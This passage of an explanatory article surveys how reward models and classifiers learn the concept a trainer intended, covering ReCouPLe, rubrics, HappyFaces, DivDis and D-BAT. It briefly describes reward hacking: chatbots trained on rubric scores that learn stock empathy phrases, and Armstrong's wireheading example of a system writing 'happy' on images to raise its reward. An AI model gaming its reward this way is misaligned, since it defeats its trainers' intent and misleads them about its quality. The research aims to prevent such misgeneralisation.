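Peng and colleagues also ran the mushroom task with 36 people, 12 for each type of question. Rewards learned from the richer answers were again more accurate. People who gave descriptions as well as feature comparisons didn't report significantly more frustration, or take significantly longer, than people who only chose between mushrooms. But with 12 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in effort. The participants had been taught a formula for tastiness, so they knew which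 features mattered, whereas people judging a chatbot's answers may not know why they prefer one.

The method can also go wrong when people leave out a feature they care about. Suppose a mushroom's value is 2 × colour + 3 × weight, and the preferred mushroom is one unit better on both. If the person mentions only colour, the method swaps the two mushrooms' weights and labels the lighter one as better, although by the person's own standard the difference in value is now 2 − 3 = −1, which makes it worse. Swapping also requires exchanging one feature while leaving everything else the same. Peng and colleagues point out that this is hard with text, where it is unclear how to exchange only the toxicity of two answers.

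### Splitting a score along the stated reason

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents ReCouPLe, a method that uses stated reasons without needing a list of features. It learns from comparisons between trajectories, which are records of what a robot saw and did, and each comparison comes with a short reason, such as "the cube is larger".

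A language model that stays fixed throughout turns the task description into a vector θ and the reason into a vector ψ. A trainable network turns the trajectory into a vector φ, and the reward is the inner product φ·θ. ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that lies along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

φ_along = ((φ·ψ) / (ψ·ψ)) × ψ, and φ_rest = φ − φ_along.

Each part has its own reward, and the two rewards add up to the total. For example, let ψ = (1, 0) and θ = (0.8, 0.6), and let the preferred trajectory be (3, 2) and the other (1, 0).

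| Trajectory | Reward along the reason | Reward from the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred, (3, 2) | 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 | 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Other, (1, 0) | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 0 × 0.6 = 0 | 0.8 |

The main loss applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the second column only, so the choice has to be predicted from the part along the reason alone. Here the predicted probability of the choice is sigmoid(2.4 − 0.8), or 83 per cent. Another loss penalises differences in the rest of the reward. In the stricter version of the method, this penalty is the squared difference, (1.2 − 0)² = 1.44, which pushes the two values together. A looser version only requires the difference along the reason to be larger than the difference in the rest. A final term stops the network from moving the entire reward into the reason's direction.

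Hwang and colleagues tested the method on simulated tasks in which a robot arm has to handle the larger of two cubes. In the picking task the larger cube was always red during training, and in the placing and pushing tasks it was always blue. The colours were swapped at test time. The table shows the share of test comparisons that each reward model got right. The models were trained on one task for the first column of results and on two tasks for the other columns. "Reason as extra loss", adapted from Peng and colleagues, also trains on the reasons but doesn't split the reward.

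| Input and test task | One task, no reasons | Two tasks, no reasons | Reason as extra loss | ReCouPLe, strict version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical state, pick | 54.0% | 60.0% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| Numerical state, place | 83.0% | 82.0% | 80.0% | 94.0% |
| Camera images, pick | 16.7% | 16.7% | 29.0% | 70.7% |
| Camera images, push | 61.0% | 67.3% | 81.3% | 98.7% |

Hwang and colleagues report that the method multiplied accuracy under such shifts by up to 1.5, which matches the rise from 54 to 82 per cent in the first row. The gains were larger with images, because the ordinary models relied heavily on colour and got most picking comparisons wrong. But when the researchers trained on four tasks with numerical input, the strict version got 86.0 per cent of the pulling comparisons right, compared with 90.7 per cent for the model without reasons.

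These results depend on the second task as well as the projection. Only training connects the direction ψ with size, so if the robot had only ever picked up large red cubes, the network could have placed "red" along ψ and fitted every label. The second task prevents this. An ordinary model can learn "red" for picking and "blue" for placing, because the two tasks have different vectors. ReCouPLe has to use one direction for both tasks, since the stated reason is the same, and size is the simplest property that fits. "Red when picking and blue when placing" would also fit, because a trajectory shows what the robot is doing, but that rule is more complicated. The stated reason helps here mainly by indicating that the two sets of labels share a feature.

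Most of the benefit also depends on excluding the features a person did not mention. When the researchers dropped the penalty on the rest of the reward, average accuracy on the swapped colours in the two-task test fell from 87 to 73 per cent, barely above the 71 per cent of the model without reasons. Peng and colleagues' swapped pairs also rely on the unmentioned features.

When only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons, ReCouPLe still got 78.3 per cent of the picking comparisons right. Using sixteen wordings of the reason worked slightly better than using one, even though the sixteen included "red cube is larger", which mentions the spurious feature. On a separate set of tasks, the looser version did better when choices had several possible reasons and the background colour was misleading. It raised accuracy from 36.7 to 79.3 per cent on one task and from 22.7 to 90.0 per cent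 on another.

These experiments were all simulated, and a program generated the reasons from the known reward. The reasons were therefore always true, or at least named something that affected the reward. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real explanations may be noisy or expensive.

### Principles and rubrics

Reasons explain choices people have already made. A developer can instead write down in advance what makes an answer good, using principles or rubrics. A principle is a general rule, such as "prefer the shorter answer if both are correct". A rubric is a list of criteria, often written for one question, that a language model checks one at a time.

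Yu and colleagues (2025) built RewardAnything, a reward model that takes a principle as input along with the answers it judges. Most reward models learn one fixed set of preferences from their training data, but RewardAnything can prefer a brief answer under one principle and a detailed answer under another without retraining. On a benchmark the researchers made to test this, existing reward models adapted poorly to new principles.

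Training on varied principles also removes some ambiguity. If the same two answers appear once under "be brief" and once under "be thorough", with opposite labels, no fixed preference for length can fit both, so the model has to use the principle. But a principle such as "be helpful" doesn't define what counts as helpful, so the model relies on its earlier training to interpret it, as a chatbot does with an instruction in a prompt.

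Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use criteria to make training examples. A language model lists the qualities that should decide between answers to a question, such as accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of these qualities, which gives a pair with a known label. Other pairs differ mainly in irrelevant ways, and the reward model learns to score them as ties. Nobody has to list the spurious features in advance. The method improved average accuracy on the first version of RewardBench by up to 5.4 per cent, and by up to 13.2 per cent in one category. The method depends on the language model changing one quality at a time, but a rewrite that adds missing facts will usually make the answer longer too.

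A rubric can also replace the single score. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) drew up a checklist from each user's instruction, had a language model and small programs check the items, and trained a chatbot on the results. The chatbot improved on all five of their benchmarks, by 4 points on one test of following instructions and 6 on another. None of the other training methods they compared improved on all five.

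Scores built from separate items can still depend on spurious features such as length. Suppose a rubric lists ten facts, and each sentence of an answer has a 5 per cent chance of mentioning each fact. On average, an answer of five sentences then covers 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 per cent of the list, and an answer of twenty sentences covers 64 per cent. The longer answer scores almost three times as high although its sentences are no better. Items that subtract points for errors or padding can offset this, but the developer has to think of them, and a plain length penalty can shift the bias to another feature.

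A language model that writes its own rubric can judge answers less accurately, because the rubric turns an occasional mistake into a rule. If the model has wrongly learned that antibiotics cure colds, it may write "recommends antibiotics" as a criterion for a question about a cold, and the correct answer will lose points every time. Without the rubric, the same model might sometimes have chosen the correct answer because it was clearer or better argued.

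Experts can catch such mistakes, but this takes a lot of work. For HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots that OpenAI published in 2025, 262 physicians helped to write 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or almost ten per conversation. Even criteria written with experts need interpreting. If one criterion is that an answer shows empathy, the model that grades the answer may check for phrases like "I'm sorry to hear that", and a chatbot trained on the score can learn to open every answer that way.

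### Cost and remaining ambiguity

| What the trainer adds | Who supplies it | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute labels | experts or other annotators | ten ratings for each of 36,369 X-rays | which part of the image each attribute label refers to |
| Features that mattered | the person making the choice | several extra answers per comparison | whether the features left out really didn't matter |
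| Reasons | the person making the choice | a sentence for some or all comparisons | which property of the behaviour the words refer to |
| A principle | the developer | one text for many questions | how the words apply to a particular answer |
| A rubric | experts or a language model | up to about ten criteria per question | what satisfies each criterion, and what the list omits |

The ten knee ratings come to 363,690 labels, but Koh and colleagues note that asking a doctor for more details about an X-ray she is already reading may cost much less than finding and X-raying another patient. A principle takes almost no effort to write, because it relies on a language model that already connects its words with the right features. Attribute labels don't require such a model, so a trainer can use them to teach a distinction that no existing model makes.

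A wrong specification can also do more damage than a missing one. Suppose a person prefers a robot's faster movements but says each time that they looked smoother. A reward model trained only on the choices could still learn to reward speed. ReCouPLe's strict version would penalise the model for this, because the method treats everything outside the stated reason as irrelevant. When people's stated reasons conflict with their choices, a method that enforces the reasons more strictly can learn less from the choices.

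## Learning several rules and asking which was meant

A trainer who hasn't noticed that two features always occur together can't say which of them the labels track. The learner can instead find several rules that fit the labels, look for inputs on which the rules conflict, and ask a person about those inputs.

### A smiling face marked "SAD"

Stuart Armstrong and his colleagues at Aligned AI, a company in Oxford, proposed HappyFaces, a small test of this idea. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes the data. Each image shows a smiling or unsmiling face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on it. In the labelled set, every smiling face has "HAPPY" on it and every unsmiling face has "SAD". The unlabelled set contains all four combinations of expression and word.

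| Image | Label | Expression | Text | Both | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, "HAPPY" | happy | happy | happy | happy | happy |
| Not smiling, "SAD" | sad | sad | sad | sad | sad |
| Smiling, "SAD" | none | happy | sad | sad | happy |
| Not smiling, "HAPPY" | none | sad | happy | sad | happy |

The last four columns show rules that fit the labels. "Both" requires a smile and the word "HAPPY", and "either" requires only one of them. Aligned AI asks for two classifiers, one for expression and one for text, because the trainer might want an emotion detector or a program that reads words. A person can then choose between the classifiers by labelling an image that they classify differently.

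The score is the two classifiers' average accuracy on a validation set with equal numbers of all four combinations of text and expression. An algorithm that learns only the text and uses it for both tasks classifies every text and half the expressions correctly, so it scores 75 per cent. Only a higher score shows that an algorithm has separated the two features.

The mix rate is the share of unlabelled images on which text and expression conflict, and the task gets harder as it falls. Aligned AI reported 92.5 per cent at a mix rate of 10 per cent, and an average of 90.3 per cent over mix rates from 0 to 30 per cent. It announced these figures before publishing the method, so they are hard to assess. The eventual aim is a method that detects the ambiguity from a single image.

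One commenter thought the benchmark was really a clustering problem. An algorithm could sort the unlabelled images into four groups, match two of them to the labelled images, and give the other two opposite labels. The two ways of assigning those labels produce the expression rule and the text rule. The method arrives at these two only because it excludes the rules "both" and "either", which give the remaining groups the same label.

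Another commenter asked how to stop people from cropping the images and training one classifier on the face and the other on the writing. Aligned AI's answer was to ask them not to, because cropping uses a person's knowledge of the features, and the benchmark tests what an algorithm can do without that knowledge.

### Which questions are worth asking

Suppose a learner has found both the expression rule and the text rule. A thousand more labelled smiling faces marked "HAPPY" would not help it choose between them, but if a person labels one unsmiling face marked "HAPPY" as "sad", the learner can reject the text rule and keep the expression rule.

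Finding a conflict by chance can take many labels. At a mix rate of 10 per cent, 16 randomly chosen images have an 81 per cent chance of including at least one conflict. At 1 per cent the chance is only 15 per cent, so the learner needs to choose which images to ask about.

In active learning, the learner chooses which examples a person labels, often those on which the current model is least certain. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* uses the tank legend to explain why this may not help. A classifier that has learned to sort images by brightness might request labels for meaningless fields of pixels at medium brightness. The user sees no tank and answers "not a tank" each time, so the classifier learns a more exact brightness threshold, but its requests never test whether the user meant tanks.

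A person looking at the same photographs might notice several possible categories and ask which one was meant. Arbital calls the machine version of this task "identifying inductive ambiguities". The learner has to notice that the training data suggest more than one plausible concept, instead of finding the exact boundary of the first concept it learned.

Some invented probabilities of "happy" show the difference on HappyFaces:

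| Image | Text rule | Expression rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, clear "HAPPY" | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Smiling, blurred "HAPPY" | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| Not smiling, clear "HAPPY" | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

A learner with only the text rule would request a label for the blurred word, because its score of 0.55 is closest to 0.5. That label would help it read blurred words. A learner with both rules would request a label for the third image, where the two rules' scores differ most, even though each rule gives a confident score. As Aligned AI points out, that label would clarify the learner's goal as well as how to classify the image.

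Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning of Robust Models*, studied a weakness of uncertainty-based querying. In their artificial example, a correlation between two features left the classifier confident but wrong across a large part of the feature space, so the method would never select points there for labelling. Their remedy uses records of where each image came from, such as the camera or region, to average the model's uncertainty over each source, and then requests labels from the source with the highest average.

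The researchers tested this on coloured digits from four sources, one of which reversed the usual link between colour and label. Their best version needed about 106 labels to reach 70 per cent accuracy on the worst group. Sampling equally from every source took about 360, and requesting labels for the most uncertain individual images took about 736. The advantage shrank when every source contained both images that followed the usual link and images that broke it, because the source was then a weaker guide to which images would break it.

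### DivDis

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, introduced DivDis, a method that learns several rules at once. It uses one network whose earlier layers feed several output layers, called heads, each of which gives its own answer. The method has four steps:

1. Train every head to predict the labels of the training examples.
2. At the same time, penalise the heads when one head's answers on unlabelled examples predict another's.
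3. Rank the unlabelled examples by how much the heads' answers differ, and ask a person to label the top few.
4. Keep the head that gets the most of these right.

The training loss is

Σᵢ L_label(fᵢ) + λ₁ × Σᵢ≠ⱼ L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ × Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ),

where fᵢ is the i-th head and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalties. L_label measures errors on the labelled examples. L_reg keeps each head's answers in roughly the expected proportions, so that no head calls every unlabelled face happy. L_MI is the mutual information between two heads' answers,

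Σ p(a, b) × log₂[p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))],

summed over every pair of answers a and b. It is zero when the answers are statistically independent.

Rewarding disagreement alone would allow a useless solution in which both heads use the same feature and the second gives the opposite of the first's answer on every unlabelled image. DivDis penalises identical heads and exactly opposite heads equally, because both pairs have a mutual information of 1 bit if each answer is equally common. On a set with equal numbers of all four HappyFaces combinations, expression and text have a mutual information of zero, while "both" and "either" have 0.12 bits. The penalty therefore favours expression and text, the pair that Aligned AI wants.

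Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a harder version of Waterbirds, from which they had removed every training image of a bird on an unusual background. The unlabelled images included such birds.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 26.5% |
| Group DRO | 47.1% |
| Two ordinary networks, choosing the better with queries | 36.0% |
| DivDis, two heads | 82.4% |

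Group DRO and Just Train Twice give more weight to exceptions in the training data, but this training data had none. They also didn't use the unlabelled images, so the comparison is uneven. The fourth row is more informative because it shows that queries help little when the candidates have all learned nearly the same rule.

DivDis used 16 extra labels in most of these experiments. In tests with complete correlations, it did better with 4 labels than last-layer retraining or ordinary training did with 128. On images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, one well-chosen label was enough to pick the better head, while random queries took up to 32 labels. Each training step takes about twice as much time and memory because it also processes a batch of unlabelled examples.

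The gains were smaller on a shortcut that occurs naturally. Lee and colleagues trained DivDis to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays, where the presence of a chest drain often reveals the diagnosis. The AUC rose from 0.717 to 0.737 for patients without a drain and barely changed for patients with one. DivDis also did worse than Just Train Twice on photographs of celebrities in which the shortcut was only partly correlated with the label. Its worst-group accuracy was 55.0 per cent, compared with 81.1 per cent for Just Train Twice. But Just Train Twice needed group labels to choose its settings, and without them its accuracy fell to 40.6 per cent.

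A trainer can sometimes choose a head without new labels. In the test with digits and vehicles, saliency maps showed that one head used the digit and the other used the vehicle. Someone who knew that the vehicle was the intended feature could choose the right head from the maps for a single training image. The trainer would then be specifying the feature after the network had learned it.

### D-BAT and the share of conflicts

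Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method, D-BAT, at about the same time. It trains one model in the ordinary way, then trains a second to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled examples. This resembles Arbital's suggestion to block the concept already learned and see whether the learner can find another.

For each unlabelled example, the second model's loss includes a multiple of

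−ln[p₁(0) × p₂(1) + p₁(1) × p₂(0)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities for the answers 0 and 1. If both models are 99 per cent sure that an unsmiling face marked "HAPPY" is happy, this term is 3.9. If the second is 99 per cent sure that it is sad, the term is 0.02. Pagliardini and colleagues proved that if two features predict the label equally well and the first model uses one of them, the second model will use the other, provided that the unlabelled examples consist of the conflicting combinations.

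When the colours of digits matched their shapes in training but were random in testing, an ordinarily trained model scored 12.3 per cent and the better D-BAT model scored 90.2 per cent. On images that joined digits to cars and trucks, the ordinary model scored 50.0 per cent and the better D-BAT model scored 73.3 per cent.

The two methods suit different data. This table assumes that one model has learned expression, the other has learned text, and "happy" and "sad" are equally common:

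| Conflicts in the unlabelled data | Mutual information, which DivDis lowers | Images on which the rules agree, which D-BAT penalises |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 100% |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 90% |
| 50% | 0 bits | 50% |
| 100% | 1 bit | 0% |

The intended pair of rules gets the lowest DivDis penalty when the rules conflict on half the images, and the lowest D-BAT penalty when they conflict on all of them. Pagliardini and colleagues used the last row to argue that mutual information is the wrong measure, because it penalises two rules that always conflict as much as two identical rules. But the third row shows an equally serious problem for D-BAT, which penalises the intended pair for agreeing on ordinary images.

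*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) confirmed this pattern on joined images of digits and vehicles. Each method did best at the share of conflicts predicted in the table, and accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points at other shares. A trainer who doesn't know which features are ambiguous won't know the share of conflicts, so they can't easily tell which method to use.

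Mitchell, Martínez del Rincón and McLaughlin (2024), in *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations*, also train two models, but don't ask which rule was meant. A "student" learns without constraints and picks up the spurious correlations, while a "teacher" learns to avoid the student's mistakes. This assumes that the feature a network learns most readily is the wrong one. On HappyFaces, that assumption could help a trainer who wants an emotion detector, but it would be wrong for one who wants a text reader.

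### Extending a concept to new situations

Armstrong sees HappyFaces as a simple case of a wider problem. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer he co-wrote, defines concept extrapolation as safely extending a concept, feature or goal defined in one context to a more general context. The difficulty is that features or concepts shift as the world changes, which the primer calls model splintering. For example, a system that has learned to treat adults may have no clear rule for a baby.

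A system can also cause the change itself. In the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022), Armstrong described images like those in HappyFaces as a toy model of wireheading, in which a system raises its reward by tampering with whatever the reward depends on. At first, the word on each image reliably indicates a smile. Once the system can change the text, it can write "happy" on any image. He proposed that the goal should change along with the system's model of the world, instead of staying tied to its original definition.

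Armstrong and colleagues (2023) tested this in the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. Their agent then saw new levels without any reward information, worked out two candidate rewards, and received one bit of information to choose between them. It went back for coins in situations where an ordinary agent stayed stuck. A "prudent" version didn't get that bit and instead maximised the average of the two rewards, which favours achieving both goals. This policy is sensible when an agent can do both, but no single answer about an unsmiling face marked "HAPPY" satisfies both rules.

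Each answer also resolves only one ambiguity. If the person chooses expression over text, the system still has to detect when smiles stop being a sign of happiness, as in Yudkowsky's example of manufactured smiles. HappyFaces and CoinRun each test a single ambiguity between two features that the researchers chose in advance.

### When the data contain no conflicts

If every unlabelled smiling face also has "HAPPY" on it, the expression and text rules give identical answers, so the unlabelled data can't separate them. Benoit and colleagues found that the performance of both DivDis and D-BAT falls to chance as conflicts between the rules disappear from the unlabelled data. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves a related limit for methods that compare labelled data from several environments. If the spurious relationship doesn't vary between environments, the stable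 feature can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. If it varies enough, the number of examples needed in one setting is proportional to 1/γ², where γ measures the variation. Doubling the variation then cuts the number of examples needed to a quarter, so data from a few very different hospitals can be more useful than data from many similar ones.

The unlabelled data don't have to match the eventual test data, though. Pagliardini and colleagues trained a tumour detector on tissue images from some hospitals and tested it on images from another. Accuracy was 80.3 per cent with ordinary training, 93.1 per cent with D-BAT using unlabelled images from the test hospital, and 88.8 per cent with D-BAT using unlabelled images from a different hospital. On the joined digits and vehicles, unlabelled pictures of frogs, cats and other things raised accuracy from 50.0 to only 58.0 per cent.

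A learner could also make the missing examples. Arbital suggests generating new pictures that distinguish the possible concepts. The edited X-rays described earlier show that this can work when someone knows what to edit, but automating it is harder. Pagliardini and colleagues did so in a two-dimensional problem by moving data points until the models made different predictions. They report that this doesn't work for deep networks on complex inputs, where a tiny, meaningless change is usually enough to make the predictions differ.

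### Too many rules, or the wrong ones

A flexible network could label the conflicting images in almost any way and still fit the training labels, and most of the resulting rules would differ in ways that no user cares about. Pagliardini and colleagues describe a particularly easy rule. If the unlabelled images look different from the labelled ones, the second model can satisfy the loss without learning a new feature, by recognising which set an image came from and reversing its answer only for the unlabelled set.

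Lee and colleagues reduce the number of candidates by treating two rules as the same if they agree on every unlabelled image. The number that remains isn't a serious problem for the labelling budget. They show that a trainer can choose the best of N heads with a probability of at least 1 − δ by labelling

2 × (ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

random examples, where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the second best. With δ = 0.05 and Δ = 0.5, this comes to 36 labels for two heads and 52 for sixteen. If Δ is 0.1, two heads need 877.

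But whether the network finds a useful set of rules among all those that fit still depends on its inductive bias. Benoit and colleagues found that replacing the best combination of architecture and pretraining with the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. By changing only the unlabelled data, they could make a simple fully connected network succeed where a standard image network did no better than chance, or the reverse.

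The intended rule may therefore be missing from the set, in which case no query can recover it. Lee and colleagues tested this with images made from four smaller pictures, each of which predicted the label. With four heads, the best head for each type of picture scored 99.4 per cent on handwritten digits, 75.1 per cent on house numbers, 66.1 per cent on clothes and 53.4 per cent on everyday objects. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Two heads did worse on all four types. Adding heads doesn't always help, though. Benoit and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from learning more than two rules in their experiments.

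Too few queries can also hide that the intended rule is missing. Suppose the trainer intends the "both" rule in the HappyFaces table, but the learner has found only the expression and text rules. The trainer labels an unsmiling face marked "HAPPY" as "sad", which fits the expression rule, so the learner adopts it. It then wrongly labels a smiling face marked "SAD" as "happy". If the learner had asked about both kinds of conflict, each rule would have got one right and one wrong, a sign that neither was the intended rule. DivDis keeps the head with the highest accuracy, so someone has to check that this accuracy is high enough.

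### Questions without a settled answer

The person may not know which rule they meant. A trainer who has seen only smiling faces marked "HAPPY" may never have considered what the label should mean when the expression and the word conflict, and members of a team may have had different purposes. When asked, they may make up a definition on the spot. They may also answer wrongly in cases they can't judge, such as the well-disguised tampering in the diamond vault.

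One commenter on Arbital's page argued that a moderately sophisticated system could predict what a person would say about each proposed classification, so the difficulty lies in giving the system an incentive to ask, not in getting it to detect the ambiguity. Another replied that designers can't assume this ability while the system is still learning from examples who the user is and what the user wants. The commenters agreed that earlier, easier inferences could guide later ones, as long as the designers think carefully about how far to trust the earliest.

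When the answer is unclear, a system can keep several rules and act more cautiously when they disagree. If the text rule gives a probability of 0.99 for "happy" and the expression rule gives 0.01, the average is 0.5. Pagliardini and colleagues tested such averages on photographs of objects from unfamiliar categories. Ordinary groups of networks often gave probabilities above 0.9 for their chosen answers, while most of the probabilities from D-BAT groups were below 0.7. A photo-sorting program can leave such images unsorted, but a system treating a patient may not be able to wait until people agree on what they meant.
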